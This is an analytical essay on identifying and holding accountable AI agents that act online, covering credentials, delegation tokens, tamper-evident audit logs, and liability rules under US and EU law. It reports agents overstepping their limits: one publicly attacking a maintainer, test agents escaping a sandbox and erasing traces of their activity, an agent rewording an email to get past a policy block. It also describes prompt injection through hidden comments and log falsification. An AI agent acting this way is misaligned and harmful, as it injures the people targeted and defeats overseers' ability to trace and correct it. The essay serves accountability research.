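The available figures suggest that very few agents identify themselves in a way that sites can check. In a study of the third quarter of 2026, Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud, found that 97.7% of the agent sessions it considered legitimate had no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented (reported in Stojan, 2026, *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*). This vendor data covers only sites that Arkose can observe and depends on Arkose's own judgement of which sessions were legitimate.

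Arkose also classified 77.4% of all agent sessions as legitimate. Together, the two figures imply that a site learns little from a missing credential. Of 1,000 agent sessions, 774 would be legitimate, and about 756 of those would have no verified disclosure. A missing credential would be most suspicious if none of the other 226 sessions had verified disclosure either. Even then, 756 of the 982 sessions without it, or 77.0%, would be legitimate. A missing credential should therefore lower a site's estimate that a session is legitimate by only 0.4 percentage points.

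This would change if most honest agents signed their requests. If 90% of the legitimate sessions had verified disclosure and none of the others did, only about 25% of the sessions without it would be legitimate. A credential's value to a site therefore depends on how many other agents have one, which gives each developer a reason to wait. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs all its outgoing web requests. Developers whose agents pass as ordinary browsers have a reason never to sign, since sites such as Amazon block agents that identify themselves.

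Companies don't seem much better at identifying their own agents. Stojan cites a research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 43% of organisations relied on shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents operate under a person's identity. In the same note, 68% couldn't reliably tell agents' actions from people's in their logs. The note is labelled as AI-assisted and not formally reviewed, and it combines vendor-sponsored surveys that used different methods, so the exact percentages don't mean much. In a separate Arkose survey of 300 business leaders, only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident.

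### What a valid credential doesn't settle

If GitHub and MJ Rathbun's blog host had both required delegation tokens, the tokens would have named the operator as the user and MJ Rathbun as the actor, with permission to propose code, comment and publish posts. If the issuer had checked the operator's name, an investigator could have obtained it from one company instead of subpoenaing several in turn. But the attack on Shambaugh would have been within the tokens' scope whether the operator had ordered it or the agent had acted on its own, so the tokens would not have changed his odds of 75 to 20 in favour of autonomy.

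A credential could record an order if it were specific enough. For example, the blog host could require the operator to approve each post by signing its exact text. A valid approval would be strong evidence that the operator had at least accepted the post. A missing approval wouldn't prove that the agent acted autonomously, because an operator could privately tell the agent what to write and have it publish somewhere that requires no approval.

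Frequent approvals also become less meaningful. Galluzzo warned about "consent exhaustion", in which people who face too many requests stop reading them. The operator who answered MJ Rathbun's reports with "you respond, dont ask me" would probably have approved its requests just as readily. Dominic Forrest of iProov, which sells biometric checks, raised a related problem at the same conference as Galluzzo. An agent can present a valid passkey, a cryptographic replacement for a password, even if no one has verified what its user wants it to do.

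Credentials don't reveal that an agent has been hijacked either, because its signature and token are still genuine. A token with narrow permissions limits the damage, since a hijacked price checker that can only search can't book forty rooms at Ana's expense.

Someone who steals an agent's key can use its identity without hijacking the agent. This is especially easy with API keys and other credentials that work for whoever holds them, such as the 1.5 million keys that Moltbook left exposed. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) says that state-backed hacking groups already use such machine credentials as a main route into critical infrastructure. It also says that when agents pass instructions and credentials to one another, cryptographic checks on the relationship are rare.

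Signing is safer because the private key never has to leave the agent's machine, but someone who breaks into the machine can still take it. Web Bot Auth has no way to announce that a key has been stolen. TravelCo can remove the key from its directory, but each site will accept the key until it refreshes its copy of the directory. The draft's example directory lets sites keep a copy for a day. If a site fetched the directory just before TravelCo removed the stolen key at noon, the thief could keep signing as TravelCo on that site until about noon the next day. A delegation token that expires after ten minutes gives a thief much less time, though a thief who has the agent's own credential may be able to request another.

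Moltbook's ownership credential was easy to obtain. Claiming an agent through an X account showed only that somebody controlled that account, and did nothing to stop mass registration. A personhood credential could have supported a limit on the number of agents per person. With a limit of five, the 17,000 or so owners in Moltbook's database could have registered at most 85,000 agents in total. But some people would then sell or lend their credentials, as they do with bank accounts, and the limit wouldn't reveal which posts any of the owners had ordered.

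Malicious operators can also run agents without credentials. Meunier and Major designed Web Bot Auth for honest operators who want sites to recognise their agents, and they accept that an agent can abandon one address and set up another. They also tell sites not to draw conclusions from an unsigned request, because it may come from an ordinary person using a browser.

The OpenAI agents on DseWiki are a harder case, because OpenAI wasn't trying to hide them and apparently didn't intend them to write there. If the company had signed every request that left its training machines, the wiki's moderator could have known in May whom to contact. The signing would have to happen in the network, outside the agents' control, since agents that look for ways around their restrictions might also drop a signature. Even then, when the agents opened pages through urlquery, the target sites would have received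 requests from urlquery without OpenAI's signature.

Some communities have banned agents instead of trying to identify them. W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026) records that a group working on digital credentials had banned all non-human agents from its mailing list, so that every message would come from an identifiable individual. The rule is simple, but moderators still have to work out which members are agents, and a human member can paste in text that a model wrote.

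### The privacy objection

Flanagan objects that identifying agents may also identify the people who use them. Someone who can link an agent's visits to different sites could learn that its user is managing a medical condition, trying to find affordable housing, or looking for a new job without telling their employer. She argues that an agent's activity may be more revealing than browsing history, because it can include what the person wanted, the limits they set and the decisions they were willing to delegate. An airline that would otherwise see only that a customer looked at several flights might learn that the customer needs one that suits a particular illness and arrives in time for a job interview.

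The delegation token in the earlier example gives the hotel Ana's name, although the hotel only needs to know that someone has authorised a search for rooms. If the price checker presents tokens naming Ana to ten hotels, those hotels can combine their records. Her identity provider learns even more, because it issues a separate token for each site and can keep a list of them all.

Flanagan points out that a site can often confirm an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. The simplest way is to let many users share one identity. Meunier and Major recommend that a Web Bot Auth key represent a company or a role, because a key tied to one person would make that person easy to track. A hotel that receives a signed request from TravelCo can't use the signature to tell Ana from TravelCo's other customers, but TravelCo can still look up the request if the hotel reports fraud.

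This protects Ana only because TravelCo has many customers. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer and publishes its key on a personal website is the only person behind that key, so every signature identifies them. Changing the key doesn't help, because Web Bot Auth treats the website's address as the identity, and that stays the same. People who want to sign requests without being identified would have to go through a large company, which would then know what their agents do.

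Delegation tokens can use pseudonyms instead. Ana's provider could replace "ana" with a random string that it uses only for that hotel. The hotel would recognise her agents when they returned, but couldn't match the string with the one another hotel received. If an agent caused damage, the hotel could report the string and the time, and the provider could look up Ana after a court order or under another agreed procedure. The provider would also need to replace the agents' names in the same way, because an identifier like "travel-agent-3" that appears at every hotel would link the visits just as well as Ana's name.

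Under this design, the provider rather than the hotel decides whether to reveal Ana's name. This suits most attribution problems well, since the hotel rarely needs a name until something goes wrong. But the provider can misuse its records, lose them to a thief or hand them to a government. Personhood credentials avoid that risk if nobody, including the issuer, can connect a pseudonym to a person. However, nobody can then identify the person after a serious crime either, and a site can only ban the pseudonym.

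Governments may settle some of these questions before engineers do. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* reports that Estonia plans to give agents digital identities and that China is preparing a national standard with a single identity framework for all agents. Chinese regulators have also called for a central platform where anyone could look up an agent's developer and how it is deployed. A register of developers need not expose users, but if it also linked each running agent to its user, officials could use it to quickly identify dissidents who use agents as well as the people behind harmful ones.

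## Audit trails that show who caused an action

A valid credential shows that an agent had permission to act, but not what led it to act. To find that out, an investigator needs an audit trail, a time-ordered record of what the agent did, on what input and under whose authority. This record usually comes from the agent's harness, the program that passes text to the model and carries out its tool calls, such as posting a message or opening a web page. A good audit trail can show that a person ordered an action, but showing that nobody ordered it is much harder.

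### What the record has to contain

| Field | Example entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Agent instance | code-helper-2, run 118 | Which running copy acted |
| Model version | The provider's exact release name | Whether other agents may do the same |
| Configuration in force | SOUL.md version 14, last edited by the agent on 3 May | Which standing instructions applied and who wrote them |
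| Trigger | Timer at 14:00, then a notification from GitHub | What woke the agent and what it read before acting |
| Authority | Token from Ana, valid for posting until 15:00 | Whose permission the agent used |
| Tool call and result | Full text of the post, and the forum's confirmation | What the agent did and whether it worked |

A log entry that lacks a detail may be useless. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that shows an agent calling a database but omits the query and the data that came back. An auditor would know that the agent had used the database, but not what data it had retrieved. In another of the paper's examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent rewrites it and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the final email, the auditor can't tell whether the agent was sending a routine message or getting round a rule.

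The configuration field would have helped in the MJ Rathbun case. A log that stored every version of SOUL.md, with its author and the time, would have shown when "Don't stand down" was added and whether the agent wrote the line itself.

### Four logs behind the same post

Suppose Ana runs an agent that fixes bugs in open-source software. The maintainer of a project called Gridlib rejects its code, and an hour later the agent posts on a forum that the maintainer turns down good code because an AI wrote it. Here are four histories that could end in that post:

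| Log | What woke the agent | Relevant standing instruction | What the agent then read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | A message from Ana's account | None | "Post that Gridlib's maintainer rejects good code because an AI wrote it" |
| Standing instruction | Timer | "If anyone rejects your code, criticise them in public" | Notice of the rejection |
| Unprompted | Timer | None | Notice of the rejection |
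| Injected | Timer | None | Notice of the rejection, and a stranger's hidden comment telling agents to post the accusation |

The model, access key, permission and tool call are the same whether a person ordered the post, a standing instruction called for it, a hidden comment prompted it or the agent made it unprompted. If the harness records only what woke the agent, the log will distinguish the ordered post but list the other three as "timer". The trigger field therefore also has to include each new piece of text the agent read and where it came from, which reveals the hidden comment. The configuration field separates the standing-instruction post from the unprompted one, but the investigator still has to check who wrote the instruction, because if the agent added it to its own file, no person specified the post.

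A log can show that the hidden comment reached the model, but not that it caused the post. The agent might have complained about the maintainer anyway, as it did in the unprompted case. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) acknowledges that audit trails provide traceability "but not causal explanation".

An investigator can get evidence of whether the comment caused the accusation by rerunning the agent from the logged state, with and without the comment. Suppose the agent posts the accusation in 40 of 50 runs with the comment and 2 of 50 without it. If the comment never prevents a post, about 95% of the accusations posted after it would not have been posted without it ((0.80 − 0.04) / 0.80). This test requires the exact configuration and text, and a provider that still offers the same version of the model.

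None of the four logs proves what anyone intended. Ana may have ordered the post because she believed the accusation, or someone else may have been using her account. If she wrote the standing instruction, she may have expected it to produce polite criticism. In the unprompted case, she may have seen the agent attack people before and not cared. The stranger may have been testing whether agents obey hidden comments, or may have been Ana using a second account.

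### Proposals for recording causes

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian designed an audit trail for organisations that develop or deploy language models. Each entry records the time, the actor, the type of event and identifiers for the model and its deployment. The entries cover technical changes, such as a new prompt template, and human decisions, such as approving a release or waiving a safety check. This is a good way to establish which configuration was in force and who authorised it. Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source library to show that developers can add such a trail with little code, but they didn't test it on a real incident. Nian and colleagues object that the design follows a model through training, release and monitoring, and lacks events for an agent's tool calls, retries and handoffs.

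*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) starts from the agent's run instead. It extends PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for describing where data came from. It records a graph linking each output to the tool that produced it, the tool to the model call behind it, and the model call to its prompt and response. An investigator could follow these links from Ana's forum post back to the hidden comment.

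The demonstration used a workflow that imitates one under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which an agent helps control a metal 3D printer layer by layer. One bad decision can affect every later layer, so the example queries include finding where an error began and what it later affected. The evaluation was preliminary, and nobody tried to falsify the record. The software recorded only the agent's ID and name, although the design allows for more.

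Nian and colleagues recommend a checkpoint between the model and its tools. The checkpoint can block a call or hold it for a person's approval, and it signs a record of the call's arguments and result. In tests they cite, a system called Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds across 1,000 calls. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so speed is not a good reason to skip these records. But Aegis recorded only which agent made the call and in what session, not the full chain of people and agents behind the request.

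These designs are more useful together. To tell Ana's four logs apart, an investigator would want both PROV-AGENT's links from the post to its prompt and a record of who last changed the configuration, like Ojewale and colleagues'.

### Proving that nobody gave an order

A log that contains no order from Ana isn't enough to show that her agent wrote the post unprompted, because the log may be missing an order. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approved every email with an attachment that its agent sent to outsiders in March. One such email without an approval disproves the claim if the list of approvals is complete. To support the claim, an auditor has to match every such email to an approval and rule out unrecorded emails.

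Orders to an agent have the same asymmetry. An authentic message from Ana specifying the post shows that it was human-directed, but the absence of a message shows that it was autonomous only if the log would have contained any message she sent. Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that if two possible histories would leave the same records, and a claim is true in only one of them, no sound rule can decide the claim from those records. If Ana controls the log, it can look the same whether she never gave an order or gave one and deleted it.

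A hash chain makes some deletions detectable. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and each entry in the chain includes the hash of the previous entry. In a simplified version, each entry is a number, and its hash is the last two digits of (7 × the previous hash) + the entry's number.

| Entry | Number | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer wakes the agent | 12 | 0 | 12 |
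| Ana orders the post | 45 | 12 | 29 |
| Agent publishes the post | 8 | 29 | 11 |
| Agent goes idle | 30 | 11 | 7 |

If Ana deletes her order, the entry for the post still lists 29 as the previous hash, but the entry before it now has a hash of 12. Anyone who checks the chain will notice the mismatch. But Ana can also recalculate every hash after the deleted entry. The post's hash becomes 92, the final hash becomes 74, and the shortened chain passes every check. Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same hash, but someone who holds the whole log can still rebuild it.

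*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a chain that mixes a secret key into every hash. In 500 trials that edited, deleted, reordered or forged entries, the software detected the tampering every time. The key protects the log from an intruder who doesn't have it, but an operator who writes the log usually has it. None of the trials removed entries from the end of the log. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic designs, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is always a valid chain, so a log with its last entries missing looks like one that ended earlier.

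An outside witness who keeps the latest hash and the number of entries can detect whether Ana has rebuilt or shortened the log. If the witness recorded "four entries, 7", Ana's three-entry version ending in 74 fails the check. The witness doesn't need to see the entries, but must receive the hash before Ana changes the log. If the witness collects it once a day, Ana has up to a day to rewrite the entries added since the last visit. She could also keep two logs and show a different one to each inspector. *NovaFabric* (2026) tries to prevent this by requiring several independent witnesses to sign each checkpoint.

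### A second record outside the harness

Even a witnessed chain can't correct an entry that was false from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of the coding agent aider, then made its harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification all 28 times because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them. None of the 16 agent frameworks Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

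A harness can also leave important events out of its log without anyone meaning to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and requested another, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the log looked complete but had gaps of this kind, including some from calls with invalid arguments.

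Dai and colleagues found these gaps by keeping a second record, outside the harness, of the messages between it and the model. Comparing the two records shows what the harness left out or added. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The model provider's stored copy of each call matched the outside record exactly, so a provider's logs could serve as the second record if the provider kept and shared them.

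The second record shows what text the model received but not who wrote it, so it may not reveal who ordered an act. If Ana's harness presents an order from her as a scheduled task, both records will give the same wrong trigger. An investigator would need to expose this with evidence from another source, such as the messaging service Ana used to send the order. If she typed the order into a file on her own computer, there may be no such evidence.

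### Where audit trails break down

Honest organisations also lose track of what caused an action. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that passes a task to a second agent, which uses a third party's add-on to call an outside service. The log records the second agent but not the first, so an investigator can't trace the action back to the person who made the original request. IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), an early draft, discusses sending audit information with each request, which would let the second agent's log point back to the first. Another IETF draft would link the authorised request to a digest of the request actually sent, so the two wouldn't match if an agent changed the request after approval.

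A shared account can also leave it unclear who acted. In Zhao and colleagues' case, the firm's mail server lists four emails from the account the agent uses, but the agent's signed log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its usual software, the log may have lost an entry, or an employee may have sent the email from the same account. Giving the agent its own account would largely rule out the last explanation.

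When agents from several companies interact, each company may have only part of the record. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings. A company that runs all the agents can impose whatever controls it likes, and companies that share an environment can agree on common rules. On the open internet, no central authority can require a stranger's agent to keep a log.

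Ojewale and colleagues suggest that companies publish signed references to their log entries, along with a few non-sensitive details. A company investigating an incident would then know which entry to ask its partner for, without either company opening its whole log to the other. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) proposes a common signed format for agents' conversations, messages and tool calls, so that investigators could combine records from different vendors. Neither idea helps if the partner has already deleted the entry or refuses to hand it over.

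Investigators also shouldn't infer from a missing log that an agent acted without permission. For one email in Zhao and colleagues' case, the firm lost the relevant hour of approvals while moving its data to new storage. Zhao and colleagues treat that email as undecidable, because the lost records may have included an approval.

Sometimes the surviving text can show which agent wrote it. Nian and colleagues describe a method that gives each agent's text its own watermark. In tests with four to six agents, it identified the source of 82–87% of the text. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, its score fell to 22–24%, compared with at most 4% for other methods. The watermark might show which agent wrote an accusation, but not who asked the agent to write it.

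An agent that can run commands on the computer where its log is stored may be able to change the log. Some of the OpenAI agents' methods erased public traces of what they had done. The harness should therefore send log entries to another machine, where the agent can't edit them. *aiAuthZ* (2026) also keeps the keys away from the software running the agent. With these protections, a hijacked agent can still do damage, but it can't easily rewrite the record of how it happened.

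Audit trails need not take up much storage. Suppose an agent makes 200 model calls, and each adds 2,000 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes of text, to its history. If the agent sends its whole history with every call, storing every prompt in full takes about 161 megabytes. Storing only the new text each time takes 1.6 megabytes, and an investigator can reconstruct the prompts from it. Someone still has to search the records, and Ojewale and colleagues expect busy systems to generate millions of them.

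Privacy is a harder problem because an agent's input may include its user's emails, medical questions and passwords. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping as little personal text as possible and storing hashes or redacted summaries where those are enough. In Ana's case, this could remove the text that distinguishes the injected post from the unprompted one. An investigator who had found the hidden comment elsewhere could still use a hash to confirm that the agent had read it, but the hash wouldn't help anyone find the comment.

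The system in *aiAuthZ* makes old content unreadable after a set period but keeps its hashes, so the hash chain remains valid. The log can then still prove that the agent made a decision and what the outcome was, but not what the agent had read. A sensible compromise would be to keep the full text encrypted until victims have had time to come forward, then erase it.

### The model's stated reasoning

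Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and *Verifiable ACRs* lists these reasoning traces among the things to record. Before treating a trace as evidence of why an agent acted, an investigator needs to know whether the model wrote it and whether it accurately describes what led to the action.

The provider's copy of the response can usually show whether the model wrote it, but someone reading only the harness's log may not think to check. Dai and colleagues gave the 14 records with an invented sentence to Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5. When asked what had happened, it quoted the sentence as the agent's own report every time, but it flagged all 14 records when asked whether they were faithful. In a separate test, three models labelled the evidence behind their own answers about agents' runs. They overstated the share of evidence that rested on something besides the agent's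 words by 18 to 55 percentage points. An investigator who uses a model to read long logs should therefore ask it for the exact entry behind each conclusion and check who wrote that entry.

*Hearsay* didn't test whether genuine reasoning describes the real cause. Ojewale and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on this concern, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Miles Turpin and others. In the injected case, Ana's agent might write that the maintainer had been unfair and that other developers deserved a warning, without mentioning the hidden comment. If the agent almost never posted the accusation when rerun without the comment, the reruns would be better evidence of the cause than its reasoning. One of PROV-AGENT's example queries retrieves "the reasoning behind the decision", but it returns the model's response, which may also leave out the real cause.

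The agent's reasoning is still useful for finding things to check. If it quotes the hidden comment, the comment must have reached the model, and the investigator knows what to remove in a rerun. If the agent writes that Ana asked for the post, the investigator can look for her message. Reasoning written before the act is more useful than an explanation the agent gives afterwards, because the model can invent a plausible motive just by reading its own post.

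In the July attack on Hugging Face, the agents' reasoning was more persuasive because other records, such as their message board, could support it. The order and timing of posts on the board don't depend on whether the model explained itself correctly. Ana's agent could write that its accusation would please her, but unless she had told it so, that would be a guess and not evidence of what she wanted.

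## Who answers when attribution is incomplete

When nobody can establish what caused an agent's act, the victim usually bears the loss unless a rule assigns it to someone else. Lawmakers can make another party liable for the harm. They can also impose duties that apply before anything goes wrong, such as keeping logs, or require whoever controls the records to prove their version of events. The operator, the model provider or the platform could be held responsible, unless they have already divided the responsibility by contract.

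### The operator answers for whatever the agent does

Under strict operator liability, the operator pays for the harm an agent does, whether he ordered the act, tolerated it or didn't know about it. A court hearing a claim over MJ Rathbun's attack wouldn't have to choose between the explanations Shambaugh rated at 75% and 20%. The operator would be liable under either, because he chose to run the agent and could have switched it off. He would also gain less by deleting an order from his log, since he would owe compensation with or without it.

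Making operators pay for the damage their agents do works only if victims can find them. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent has a 10% chance each year of doing $5,000 of damage, and that its operator could prevent this by spending $300 a year on reviewing its posts. The review is worth the money because it avoids an expected loss of $500. But if victims identify only one operator in three, the operator expects to pay about $167 a year in damages and will probably skip the review. Victims would have to find at least 60% of operators for the review to be worth its cost to him. Tripling the damages would also restore the incentive, but a hobbyist who was caught would owe $15,000.

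Strict liability is harshest on operators whose agents were hijacked by outsiders. Tech Policy Press' *Surprise the One Being Ripped Off by Your AI Agent Is You* warns that agents carry out instructions their owners never gave, and calls for plain-language logs that owners can read. A court could reduce an operator's liability if she showed which text hijacked the agent and that she took reasonable precautions, such as limiting its permissions. She should have to produce this evidence because she holds it. But she could have staged the hijacking, so the court should ask for a second copy of the record, for example from the model provider.

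Operator liability suits open models because a person who runs a model at home is still its operator, even though no provider has logs. It doesn't burden volunteers who write agent software but don't run other people's agents. It lets people speak anonymously until a victim with a plausible claim asks a court to identify them. Its main weakness is that many operators couldn't pay a large judgment, and compulsory insurance would price some hobbyists out.

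Digital Today, citing a Business Insider report of 16 March, writes that Moltbook adopted operator liability a few days after Meta acquired it. The new terms make users fully responsible for their agents' actions and give the agents no legal rights. According to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*, users are also solely responsible for what their agents fail to do. The site accepts users from the age of 13, so a child could be solely responsible for an agent.

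The terms are an agreement between Moltbook and its users. If an agent defames someone who never accepted them, the terms alone can't remove any claim that person has against Meta. They also don't help that person find the agent's owner, since most registered agents still have no verified link to one. If the terms had applied in January, when Moltbook's mistake left the database open and let anyone post as any agent, a literal reading would have made owners responsible for anything other people posted as their agents.

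### Amazon v. Perplexity

A US appeals court has considered who acts when an AI agent shops for a user. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's computer. When a user asks its Assistant to find something on Amazon, the Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order issued before trial, on 9 March.

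The Ninth Circuit vacated that order on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The court read "whoever" as covering people and companies, and held that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, so on the evidence before the court it was the user who had accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

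Amazon had argued that the Assistant navigated the site autonomously under the direction of Perplexity's servers, so its actions were Perplexity's. The judges weren't persuaded, partly because courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity. EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the result. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

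The decision doesn't establish that an agent may hide what it is. Perplexity's choice not to send a user-agent string disclosing the agent was central to the dispute, and the companies also disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon blocked the Assistant. But the court decided only who had accessed Amazon's computers, which didn't require a ruling on concealment.

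It also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of compensation for civil wrongs, and whether a company with more control over its agent would count as accessing the site. In comments appended to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the blog's host, Eric Goldman, writes that courts may now examine how a software company facilitates its users' activities. At some point the company will become the legally relevant actor, but nobody knows where that point is. Goldman expects inconsistent rulings and high defence costs.

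Comet's users had asked it to shop for them. But if an agent breaks into a server nobody told it to enter, the court's reasoning could leave no obvious offender under the CFAA, because the law requires intentional access, the agent isn't a person, and the operator may not have intended the break-in. A prosecutor could still argue that the operator knew what the agent was doing and let it continue, so the date the operator found out could be crucial. A victim suing for negligence wouldn't have to prove that anyone intended the break-in.

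### The model provider keeps logs and reports incidents

Lawmakers could require model providers to keep logs, respond to abuse reports and disclose incidents, without making them liable for everything their customers' agents do. The provider may have the only record connecting an act to an account, which a victim can't search.

The main drawback is the loss of privacy, because most customers whose input is stored will have harmed nobody. A narrower duty would require the provider to keep logs briefly, perhaps for 30 days, and to preserve the matching records when a victim reports a time and a passage of text. The provider would reveal the customer's identity only under a court order. Victims who discovered the harm after the logs were deleted would get nothing, but this still seems better than storing everyone's prompts for years.

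A logging duty would be a greater burden for a small host than for OpenAI, so it should probably grow with the number of customers. The duty can't cover a model that runs on the operator's own computer. Some operators would therefore switch to such models to avoid logging, and malicious operators would have the strongest reason to switch.

The EU's logging duties don't fill this gap. Articles 12, 19 and 26 of its AI Act require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and require the companies that supply or use them to keep the logs they control for at least six months. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III, which contains these articles.

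Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. An agent that posts on a forum or fixes open-source code wouldn't normally be high-risk, so even after those dates the articles probably wouldn't require anyone to log what an agent like MJ Rathbun had read.

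Incident disclosure matters most when the company responsible knows more than the victim. People at OpenAI were reading the German wiki on 21 June, but the public learned about the agents in September from outside researchers. If the people at OpenAI had understood what they were seeing, a duty to notify affected sites within a fixed number of days would have given the wiki's moderator an explanation much sooner.

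As enacted in 2025, California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law's definition of these incidents mostly concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An incident in which agents swap answers on a wiki might not qualify, and a report to the state wouldn't necessarily reach the wiki's moderator.

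Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. But the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that this exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI had intended its agents to attack targets inside a test, and lawyers could argue over whether the agents' escape turned it into testing in real-world conditions.

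A disclosure duty can also make careful companies look worse than careless ones, because a company that monitors its agents poorly finds fewer incidents to report. Regulators could partly correct for this by investigating why a company missed an incident that outsiders found. A company reporting an incident could avoid teaching others the method used by telling the regulator and the victims first, then publishing the details after the affected sites have fixed the weakness.

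### The platform verifies operators or labels agents

A platform is often the only party a victim can find. It can also limit how many accounts one person opens, which a victim can't do by suing later. But if platforms verify every operator, people can no longer speak anonymously through an agent. An employee who wants to expose misconduct might use an agent because colleagues would recognise her writing.

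Requiring every agent on Moltbook to have a verified owner would affect many people for each culprit it found. If the site had suspended all agents without a verified owner on 1 October, about 2.7 million of its 2.92 million registered agents would have lost access, although many had probably never posted. By comparison, 10a Labs classified about 1.5% of the posts in its early sample as explicitly malicious.

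Pseudonymous credentials from an issuer that reveals names only under a court order would preserve most anonymous speech. A platform could let each person run up to five agents this way and require more information from anyone who wanted to run more than five. This is less safe in a country where the courts would readily order the issuer to identify a dissident.

Disclosing that an agent is an AI reveals less than naming who is behind it, but the EU has required this disclosure since 2 August 2026. Under Article 50(1) of the AI Act, companies that supply an AI system meant to interact directly with people must design it so that those people know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission lists social media bots and coding agents among the systems covered. It adds that an agent must disclose the person on whose behalf it is acting. If the supplier can't tell in advance whether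 the agent will interact with people, it should design the agent to identify itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely.

If suppliers followed this guidance, many attribution problems would be much easier to solve. But the guidelines aren't binding, and Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI. A supplier could therefore reasonably argue that the Commission had added the duty to name the person behind the agent. Naming that person in every conversation would also end anonymous speech through agents, unless a pseudonym were enough.

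Article 50 may not cover free agent software. The Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to Article 50, but the article's duties don't apply to suppliers of open-source components that aren't AI systems in themselves. OpenClaw needs a separate model to do anything, so its developer could argue that it is only a component. Even if the duties do apply, an operator who can edit SOUL.md may be able to remove the instruction to disclose.

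Under Article 50, organisations must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An operator who claimed this exception would be admitting that he saw the post. The requirement doesn't apply to individuals acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, which might have excused MJ Rathbun's operator.

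Suppliers must also mark generated content in a form that software can detect. The deadline is 2 December 2026 for systems that were on the market before August, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. The deadline for making watermark detection work across systems is 2 February 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI Generated Content*.

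The Act does not impose these labelling duties on platforms that only distribute other people's content. The Commission encourages such platforms to preserve labels and help users detect generated material, and they may have obligations under other laws. Moltbook also gives agents instructions through its heartbeat file, so it is harder to describe as a passive host. But operators still decide to connect their agents, so they, rather than Moltbook, probably count as using the AI under the Act.

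### Contracts that allocate roles in advance

Companies whose agents deal with each other regularly can settle many of these questions in advance. A hotel and TravelCo, the invented travel-agent company, could agree on who keeps which logs, who can stop an agent, and who compensates a guest if the records don't show what went wrong. The agreement on compensation is especially useful because it doesn't depend on anyone finding the cause.

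Article 25(4) of the AI Act, as amended by the European Union's Omnibus, includes a limited requirement of this kind. A company that supplies a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the suppliers of its models, tools and components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free open-source tools and components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models aren't. The exemption protects volunteers who couldn't negotiate separately with every company that uses their code.

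Contracts work less well between strangers. Someone who connects a malicious agent to the internet, for example, won't negotiate over its logs first. Reid and colleagues argue that the available controls depend on how much governance the interacting agents share, and that controls in open environments increasingly require public infrastructure and collective action.

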